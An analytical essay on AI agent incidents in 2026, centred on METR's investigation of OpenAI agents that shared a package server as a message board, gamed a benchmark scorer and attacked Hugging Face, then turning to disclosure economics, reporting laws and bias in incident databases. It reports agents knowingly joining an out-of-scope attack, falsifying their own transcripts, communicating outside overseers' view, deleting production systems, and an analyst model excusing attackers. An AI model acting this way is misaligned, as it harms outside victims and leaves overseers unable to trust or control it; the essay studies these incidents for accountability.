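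OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents shared a server that supplied software packages, and on July 8 some began using it to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board by July 13. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face's systems. A large group stopped at the same moment early on July 12, but METR couldn't determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

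Hugging Face traced about 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Six days on site

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt worked as a contractor for METR. The team made three visits between July 29 and August 16 and published its report on August 26. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

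OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The company also set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence came from July 7 or later.

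The investigators worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for traces of the break-in. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen because the agent in each had used the message board. Some of these were already in the first set. The extra transcripts corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent that had sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators had taken the word for a stage in some joint project.

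METR also tested whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI supplied both records, but hiding an important agent would have required removing it from both.

### What the agents were after

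According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that this was not their main aim. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little need for the solutions.

The instructions allowed only the specified vulnerability and stated that any other approach would fail. The agents also concluded from the benchmark's published paper that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for other approaches. They therefore looked for a general way to get past it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

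OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had generated. The agents' mistake about the scoring is therefore a plausible but-for cause of the attack, since without it most of them would have had no reason to target Hugging Face. But correcting the mistake would be a poor fix, because agents that knew how the test was scored would still have cheated, only sooner and within OpenAI's systems.

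METR inferred these aims from messages and chains of thought, which should be treated as cautiously here as in the Anthropic incidents. Some of the agents' actions fit the stated aim. Agents with little budget left ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others information about the scorer, which is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing only its own score. However, the agents who recruited them did so partly by pointing out that the recruits had already spoiled their own chances and had nothing to lose.

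METR also found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the shared project and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. Testing that explanation was outside the agreed questions.

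### Tasks with no solution

ExploitGym estimates that about 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified vulnerability. These were included unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability is usable. OpenAI added a question about whether these tasks contributed to the incident, and METR concluded that they did. An agent that could not solve its task searched widely for a way to cheat, which led it to the package server and so to the other agents. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its own task was impossible and wanted to ask for ideas.

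Anthropic used reruns to show that an impossible task with no exit led its internal research model to attack outsiders. METR had only transcripts, and only from agents that had used the board. Those transcripts show how an impossible task could lead to an attack, but not how often it did. If 20,000 agents had worked on evenly distributed tasks, at least 6,000 would have had an impossible one, five times the number that ever used the board. Many of those that didn't use it may have run out of budget early or never noticed the messages. A sample of their transcripts would have helped to show what an agent needed, besides an impossible task, before it joined in.

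Outsiders also can't work out how likely each model was to attack, because OpenAI redacted some of the figures about the size of these experiments. HPIM accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%, but HPIM may have been running in far more copies.

Other possible causes lay with OpenAI. Agents had already gained administrator access to the package server on June 26 and were using it to exchange messages. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI investigated, moved to a fresh copy of the server, and approved new experiments on July 7. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, as is usual in such tests. METR thought the classifiers would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but the agreement did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so METR did not investigate that or the decision to restart.

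### Gaps and false entries in the records

Investigators normally check other evidence against the transcripts, but here the agents had deliberately falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the examples METR found were obvious tests. It looked for subtler ones and found none, and it reasoned that if agents had falsified records on a large scale, some clumsier attempts would probably have been visible too. This is a fair argument that large-scale falsification was unlikely, but METR acknowledged that a good enough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

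Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset and wiped the latest steps. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

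OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the computers it ran on and could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the copy in a way that mattered. But METR had no transcripts from those last days because they were outside the agreed dates. A company can avoid this uncertainty by continuously copying its logs to a system that its agents can't reach.

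The victim's records are useful for the same reason. Hugging Face reported cutting the agents off on July 13, which matches what METR saw in the transcripts. METR relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in.

### An AI model as analyst

Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents searched the transcripts, classified messages and picked out passages for the investigators to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was difficult to check.

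Some of the agents' mistakes were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

More seriously, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had given the change an innocent description. The Sol agent that summarised this did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board and might also have had the owner's approval. Anthropic's monitor had made a similar mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

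METR warned that the anecdotes Sol selected might make the agents look less deceptive and better coordinated than they were. This bias could have affected one of the report's more reassuring findings, that agents that wanted to alter their transcripts were trying to fool the automated scorer and not people. The finding may well be true, since the agents were preoccupied with the scorer, but METR could not read enough of the transcripts itself to rule out that Sol had interpreted them too charitably. The count of messages and the finding that the scorer had no transcript check depend much less on Sol's judgement.

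METR also could not rule out that Sol had lied to protect other agents, although it found no specific case. Better prompts reduced some of the errors. Investigators could measure the remaining errors with planted examples, as they would when testing a log search, or give a sample of the same transcripts to another developer's model and compare the two readings.

### The model nobody could rerun

METR could not query HPIM because OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. The investigators therefore could not run the kind of experiments that Anthropic ran on its incidents.

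Several of the causes suggested by the transcripts would have been simple to test this way. An investigator could restart HPIM from the point where an agent first discovered the message board, and compare how often it joined in:

- with a task it could solve, or permission to give up on an impossible one
- with a statement that the scorer would check only the flag
- with the other agents' messages removed, or with a reminder that it must work alone

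Rerunning these agents would have been harder than rerunning an agent that worked alone, because each agent's choices depended on what hundreds of others wrote, and the recorded messages contain no replies to anything new that a restarted agent might post. But investigators could often have seen within a few steps whether the restarted agent took up an assignment to attack Hugging Face.

Investigators could have tested the same factors in reruns with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available. But that model was behind only about one attacker in twenty, and HPIM might have responded differently. OpenAI said it had encrypted HPIM rather than deleted it, so tests on HPIM may still be possible if the company restores access.

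### What METR had asked for

METR published a proposal for such investigations on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Under the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, companies would keep systematic records of incidents, and independent researchers would lead the investigations of the most serious ones or at least review them in depth. The investigators would first establish what the agents did and how they reasoned, then trace the behavior to its origins in training. METR acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months and that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

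The table compares the proposal with what METR received at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | Granted at OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| **Questions** | |
| Which models took part, and under what conditions | Yes, but not how well the safeguards worked |
| How the agents' reasoning developed | Yes |
| Whether agents deceived people or colluded with each other | Yes |
| Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | No |
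| Whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | No |
| How training produced the behavior, and whether the planned fixes would address it | No |
| **Access** | |
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 from the agreed dates, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Yes, with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | No |
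| For a deeper study, training without parts of that data | No |

OpenAI gave METR most of what it needed to describe the incident, but very little that would help explain it. The only question about causes was one that OpenAI added, and it concerned the benchmark rather than the model's training or the company's decisions. The unsolvable tasks were probably a cause. The report leaves out other causes because of the agreement, so their omission isn't evidence of how much they mattered.

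METR could describe the scope and general terms of its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The company removed some numbers and some background on how it had trained and used HPIM. It also limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred, so the public version paraphrases many of them.

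### Was it independent?

Critics argued that nobody should call the result independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed to only some of the questions, supplied all the internal data and held the right to redact. It could also decline to invite METR back. Some critics wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. One argued that METR should have withdrawn when it learned that agents had been coordinating before the period it was allowed to study in detail.

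METR's own account supports part of this criticism. The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. A reader can accept this and still suspect that the tone or emphasis would have been different if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

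The repeat visits addressed the complaint about data well. After METR said that its first set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger one, which METR was able to test. The complaint about scope still stands, because the dates and questions stayed the same throughout. For the period before July 7, METR saw one transcript and otherwise had OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps.

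METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text said so. This statement is useful evidence because METR doesn't make it in every report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR but redacted nothing. Readers of the OpenAI report therefore have some reason to believe that METR would have told them if the redactions had removed most of its important evidence.

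Refusing to take part would have protected METR's reputation for independence but left the public with less evidence. The investigation replaced a simple explanation about stolen answers with a better-supported one about a scorer, and it showed that the agents had joined the attack while recognizing that it was wrong. OpenAI drew on these findings for its own report. People may mistake METR's description of the agents' behavior for an independent judgment of OpenAI, which METR had no permission to give.

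### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Unlike OpenAI's terms, Anthropic's agreement with METR doesn't confine METR to the period of the incidents. Anthropic also said it intended to give METR as much time as it considers necessary. If the initial term began with the announcement, it would have ended on November 4, but METR's findings still don't appear to be public.

METR's two publications on Anthropic from October and November cover other topics. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's own risk report, under an older and more restrictive arrangement. If METR can use the models from the incidents, it could repeat Anthropic's experiments with its own branch points, edits and graders, which it could not do with HPIM.

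## Why companies publish or withhold incident reports

Anthropic could probably have kept its incidents quiet. No law appears to have required it to publish them or to let METR investigate, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Economists have long studied when a company gains by publishing bad news, and their models help explain what AI companies did in 2026.

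### Why silence should fail

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a seller who can prove the quality of a product gains little by hiding it, because buyers will assume the worst. Suppose five vendors sell similar agents, which caused zero, one, two, three and four serious incidents respectively last year. Buyers would pay $100 a month for an agent with no incidents and $10 less for each incident. Buyers know the range but not which vendor had which number.

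If five vendors have had zero, one, two, three and four incidents, and buyers take $10 off a $100 price for each incident they expect, then buyers pay every vendor $80 when nobody publishes. The vendor with no incidents can prove its record and charge $100, so it publishes. The other four average 2.5 incidents, which lowers their price to $75, so the vendor with one incident does better by publishing and charging $90. The price for vendors that haven't published then falls to $70, and the vendor with two incidents publishes. It falls again to $65, and the vendor with three publishes. Buyers can now infer that the last vendor had four incidents, so they pay it $60 even if it publishes nothing. Economists call this process unraveling.

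Whether companies publish incident reports depends on three conditions. Buyers must know that each vendor has something to report, publishing must cost nothing, and buyers must be able to trust what a vendor publishes. The market for AI agents doesn't reliably meet any of them.

### Why it often succeeds

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) removes the first condition. Suppose five of ten vendors know their numbers, as before, and the other five have never searched their logs, so they have nothing to publish. Buyers can't tell these five from a vendor that is hiding its number. If the vendors with three and four incidents also stay silent, the seven silent vendors average about 2.4 incidents and can charge about $76. Either of those two would get less by publishing, so unraveling stops.

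This fits AI agents well, because a company can hold the log of an incident for months without anyone reading it, as Anthropic did. In Dye's model a company is uninformed by chance, but an AI company can also decide not to search its logs. A search may reveal an incident that the company must then either publish or knowingly conceal.

Robert Verrecchia removed the second condition in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). If publishing costs each of the original five vendors $12 a month in legal work and unwelcome attention, the vendors with no incidents and one incident still publish. The vendor with two would keep $68 after costs, less than the $70 it gets by staying silent, so it and the two worse vendors don't publish. In practice the cost probably rises with the severity of the incident, which gives the vendors with the worst news even more reason to stay silent.

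The attention that follows disclosure is a real disadvantage for companies. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Two days after Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another organisation during a test, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Mark Zuckerberg a letter questioning the company's safeguards, monitoring and governance.

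### The motives on each side

An agent vendor has several reasons to withhold a report:

- **Liability.** A published cause can help a plaintiff or a regulator. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI disclosed its role, according to Mission Local.
- **Legal privilege.** US courts often protect material that a company's lawyers commission to prepare for litigation, which is a reason to run an investigation through lawyers and write little down elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes CrowdStrike, a security company, as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel".
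- **Trade secrets.** The causes of a model's behavior may lie in training methods that the developer doesn't want competitors to see.
- **Privacy.** Logs contain information about customers and victims. In July, Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the rest to protect the organisations affected.
- **Sales.** Customers may hesitate to buy an agent that has destroyed someone's data.

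Companies also have reasons to publish. A company that reports its own failure may earn trust, and the first account of an incident often shapes later coverage. A legal duty can force a company to publish. A victim who has already posted about the incident can also force a response, although it may be only a short reply. Replit's chief executive answered Jason Lemkin publicly within days, but the company doesn't appear to have published the promised postmortem.

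Companies face less pressure to publish when victims blame themselves. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, erased a live website and years of course data belonging to the engineer Alexey Grigorev. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation had misidentified which systems were real. In his own published account, Grigorev said he had over-relied on the agent. Anthropic had not responded to Fortune's request for comment when the article appeared.

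### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

The same motives affect which cause a company names when it does speak publicly. In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system, part of Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026) cited four people familiar with the matter, who said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that the company gave AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers had also not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

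Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

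These accounts hardly conflict over what happened in December. In its post, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the Financial Times reported the permissions problem. Either a narrower role or a less drastic repair would have prevented the deletion, so both the permissions and Kiro's choice could be but-for causes. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but judging Kiro depends on how likely an experienced engineer would have been to do so when faced with the same fault. Amazon could estimate how often Kiro would do so by rerunning it on a copy of the system. The company's main fix, mandatory peer review for production access, would catch a bad deletion by either a person or an agent, so it doesn't help outsiders decide between the explanations.

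Amazon also had a commercial reason to prefer the "user error" explanation. As GeekWire pointed out, it sells these tools to AWS customers. "User error" put the fault in an employee's settings instead of the product. The explanation may still be correct, but AWS never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't check.

Denials also need careful reading. The Financial Times had reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, and Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing which business had the outage and not whether it occurred.

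Amazon's internal and public explanations differed more clearly in March 2026, after a series of outages in its shopping business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note that listed "novel GenAI usage" among the contributing factors. According to Nolan, CNBC reported that the reference to AI had been removed from the note by the time of the meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". Staff may have deleted the reference because it was wrong, and Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its early claims. But a company can also believe that AI contributed to an outage and still deny that AI was "the cause", because a contributing factor has to meet a lower standard. Readers comparing an internal postmortem with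 a press statement therefore need to know which standard each one uses.

### Who disclosed what in the summer of 2026

The disclosures about AI models that attacked outside systems came in quick succession:

| Date | Who disclosed | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face, as the victim | Its own systems detected the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Hugging Face's post; an internal alert on July 19 |
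| July 30 | Anthropic, three incidents | OpenAI's disclosure; Anthropic's review began on July 23 |
| August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | An incident in its own test of Claude Mythos 5 |
| August 5 | Meta | A press report based on unnamed sources |
| September 5 | OpenAI, a separate incident on a German wiki | Outside research and a Reuters report on September 4 |
| September 9 | Anthropic, a fourth incident | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR |

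Every disclosure by a model's developer followed some outside prompting. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and told the public a day later. By then Hugging Face had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, including the hostname of an OpenAI server, so staying silent would have been risky as well as hard to defend.

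Anthropic was under less pressure, since its victims had not complained. It said it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It may simply have learned of a danger it hadn't thought to look for, but under Dye's model the disclosure could also have made silence more suspicious. Outsiders had little reason before July 21 to think that a silent developer had searched its test logs, but afterwards they could expect it to have done so. Suppose that ten of eleven vendors have now searched, and that two found no incidents, two found one, and so on up to four. If only the two worst vendors and the one that hasn't searched stay silent, buyers will pay each of them about $67. The vendors with three incidents, which gained from silence before, now do better by publishing and charging $70.

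A rival's report can also affect what a company writes. In its July post, Anthropic listed four differences from OpenAI's case: it had found the incidents itself, its models had used an open connection instead of a new vulnerability, the failure was closer to an operational one, and its most recent model had stopped when it recognised a real target. Its later analysis weakened the last two points. Anthropic attributed its early overconfidence to haste, as it had found the open connection within a week but had not had time to test why the models used it. The comparison with OpenAI gave Anthropic another reason to favour the milder interpretation, although nothing shows that this influenced the staff who wrote the post.

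Other parties described the same contractor's mistake in ways that suited them. Anthropic wrote of a "misunderstanding" between itself and the contractor, Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* revealed Meta's incident. Meta then attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters. Irregular called it the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had already disclosed and said there had been no sandbox escape. These statements are compatible, but Meta's drew attention to the contractor and Irregular's made the event sound like old news. Google later confirmed, in a report quoted by Willison (2026), that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular.

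Early disclosures also leave things out. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its longer report in August revealed that the company had missed earlier chances to stop it. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving each other notes on the package server since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, around May 26. On June 27, staff traced a monitoring alert to the benchmark but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI could hardly have assembled this history in a day, but someone who read only the first post would have had no reason to count the company's response to earlier warnings among the causes.

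### The incident OpenAI didn't report

OpenAI did not disclose the German wiki incident while it was publishing its findings on Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes research showing that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a German-language coding site, as a message board from mid-May and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that the company confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story.

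OpenAI explained that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That is a reasonable test of whether an event is news, but leaving out repeat cases makes it harder to learn how often a cause recurs. Outsiders also couldn't judge the similarity until someone other than OpenAI published the evidence. Reuters later reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, had counted 18 more undisclosed sites that the agents used between May and July.

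Legal caution may have played a part, but the evidence is thin. According to Reuters, as summarised in The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki*, some investigators at OpenAI wanted to examine the wiki activity more closely. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, and promised a framework within weeks.

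### What the law requires

Most of the incidents described so far fall outside the definitions in the three laws often mentioned as remedies for this kind of nondisclosure. Sidhu and colleagues compare those definitions.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
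| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same events as SB 53 | 72 hours |

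SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main ones, in some cases until August 2028. Article 73 has little effect on a system until the rules that classify it as high-risk apply.

The Replit deletion would fall outside all three laws. An agent that builds apps is not normally a high-risk system under the EU Act, whose categories cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Replit built its agent on another company's models, so the duties of frontier developers would not apply to it. The California State Assembly explains that a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The deletion hurt nobody, and the loss of one company's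 database is far below the damage threshold.

Far more serious events fall outside SB 53 too. A state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had shown why this was likely. The only category that doesn't require actual harm covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". An investigator may be unable to tell whether an incident meets these conditions until after the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt.

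OpenAI has signed a separate European code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly.

A lower threshold alone wouldn't give the public much more information. The text of SB 53 exempts reports made under it from California's public records law, and Arnold and Llerena say these reports need contain little more than a date and a brief summary. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This could benefit OpenAI as well as the public, because a company that discloses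 incidents would no longer be at a disadvantage if every developer had to do the same.

### Do reporting duties work?

Experience with data-breach laws suggests that a broad duty changes how much companies report. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and generally gives organisations 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office received about 14,000 reports in roughly the first year, up from about 3,300 in the year from April 2017 (*GDPR: One Year On*, 2019). A fourfold rise in a single year is hard to explain without the new duty, though some of it may reflect more breaches or greater awareness. Most of the reports required no further action from the organisation, so the regulator had to sort through many minor cases.

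*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) concluded that companies tended to withhold the more severe attacks when they could decide for themselves what was serious enough to report, as Dye's model predicts. It studied US-listed companies, which at the time had to disclose attacks only if they judged them important to investors. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, but by about 3.6% when outsiders revealed one that the company had withheld. The larger fall may also partly reflect investors punishing the concealment itself, and the study could not include attacks that nobody ever revealed.

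The GDPR may already cover some deletions by agents, because it counts the accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a breach. A European company whose agent deleted its customer table might have to report the loss even if no AI law applied. The notification would have to describe the data, the likely consequences and the company's response, but not the agent's prompt, its permissions or why it ran the command.

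## How public reports distort the apparent mix of causes

When a company doesn't disclose an incident and no law requires it to, the public learns of the incident only if someone else reports it. Some incidents are more likely than others to be reported, and this selection effect can make a rare cause look like the usual one even if every published report is accurate.

### From the failure to the database

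Before a researcher can count an incident, someone must notice the harm, blame an agent for it, post about it and be believed. The press must then cover the story, and someone must add it to a database.

Sudden losses are the easiest to notice. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev saw that his course platform was down the same night Claude Code erased it. If the agent had instead entered the wrong mark for one student in fifty, he might not have noticed for months.

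Someone who finds a wrong mark may blame a colleague or a faulty import rather than the agent. Disobedience is easier to attribute to an agent, because the chat shows both the instruction and the breach. A misconfiguration implicates the person responsible for the settings, as when Amazon attributed the outage involving its Kiro agent to "user error".

A person who could report an incident has reasons to keep quiet. When Grigorev published a frank account of his own mistakes, one reader asked in reply whether he had also blogged about wiping a server by hand. People also have little reason to post about losses they can undo. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files in July 2025 while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. In the Hacker News discussion of his post, reproduced on the site frontpage, several programmers mentioned, only in response to someone else's story,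 that Claude had deleted files of theirs. One had asked it to remove a single function and lost the whole file. Another called a similar loss "not a big deal" because version control had a copy.

When an agent apologises, its apology gives reporters both evidence and a headline. Gemini told Gupta "I have failed you completely and catastrophically", and the Replit agent's confession spread in the same way. A wrong figure in a table comes with no such quotation. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* opens with the remark that "everyone loves a good story about agent bots gone wrong".

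Even similar losses get unequal attention. The AI Incident Database has one news report for *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* and five for the Replit deletion of the same month. It has 28 for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly assumed readers had seen Jason Lemkin's post about Replit, but had only "stumbled on" Gupta's himself. Sean McGregor, who started the database, wrote in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational.

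Modest differences at each filter compound into a large one. An incident with a 68% chance of passing each of six filters has a 10% chance of passing them all, while an incident with a 46% chance at each filter has about a 1% chance.

### 1,000 incidents and 27 records

Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year, each with one main cause. In 200 the agent disobeyed a clear instruction, in 600 someone misconfigured the permissions or the environment, and in 200 the agent made an error that damaged data without any visible sign. If 10% of the first group, 1% of the second and 0.5% of the third become public, the public record contains 20, 6 and 1 of these incidents respectively. Disobedience then accounts for about 74% of the publicly reported incidents, but only 20% of all incidents.

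The ratio of two causes in the public record equals their true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their publication rates. Here there is one case of disobedience for every three misconfigurations, but disobedience is ten times as likely to become public, so the record shows 3.3 cases of disobedience for each misconfiguration. Collecting more reports doesn't correct the distortion if the publication rates stay in the same ratio. If the publication rate for every cause were ten times higher, the record would hold 270 incidents and disobedience would still make up 74% of them.

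The apparent share moves a long way when the rates change, while the 1,000 incidents stay the same:

| Disobedience made public | Misconfigurations made public | Silent errors made public | Number in the record | Apparent share of disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 40, 6, 1 | 85% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 20, 6, 1 | 74% |
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 20, 6, 10 | 56% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.5% | 20, 18, 1 | 51% |
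| 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 4, 6, 1 | 36% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 2, 6, 2 | 20% |

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If one famous deletion makes journalists more interested in stories about disobedient agents, and the publication rate for those incidents doubles from 10% to 20%, the record will contain twice as many of them even if the agents haven't changed. Chance also distorts the record because the counts are small. With 200 silent errors and a publication rate of 0.5%, there is a 37% chance that the record contains none of them.

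### False links between causes

Publicity can also make unrelated causes look connected. Suppose that of 1,000 incidents, 200 involve disobedience, 500 involve an over-broad credential, and some involve both. The two causes are independent, so half of the incidents with disobedience involve an over-broad credential, as do half of those without. The table compares two ways the press might choose its stories. Incidents that attract attention have a 10% chance of becoming public, and the rest have a 1% chance.

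| Causes present | All incidents | Record if either cause attracts attention | Record if only the combination does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Disobedience only | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Broad credential only | 400 | 40 | 4 |
| Neither | 400 | 4 | 4 |

If either cause is enough for a story, 50% of the disobedient agents in the record had a broad credential, compared with 91% of the others. A researcher might conclude that disobedience and broad credentials tend not to occur together. If only the combination is enough for a story, 91% of the disobedient agents had a broad credential, compared with 50% of the others, and the researcher might conclude that broad credentials encourage disobedience. Both patterns come entirely from which incidents became stories. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after a physician who described it in hospital patients.

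The association between two causes, measured as an odds ratio, is the same in public reports as among all incidents only if the publication rate for incidents with both causes, multiplied by the rate for those with neither, equals the rate for those with only the first cause multiplied by the rate for those with only the second. Nobody can check this from the public record, so a correlation between causes in a database of news stories is weak evidence of a correlation among incidents.

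### What the databases let in

Three public databases supply much of the data for studies of AI incidents, and their entry rules add selection of their own.

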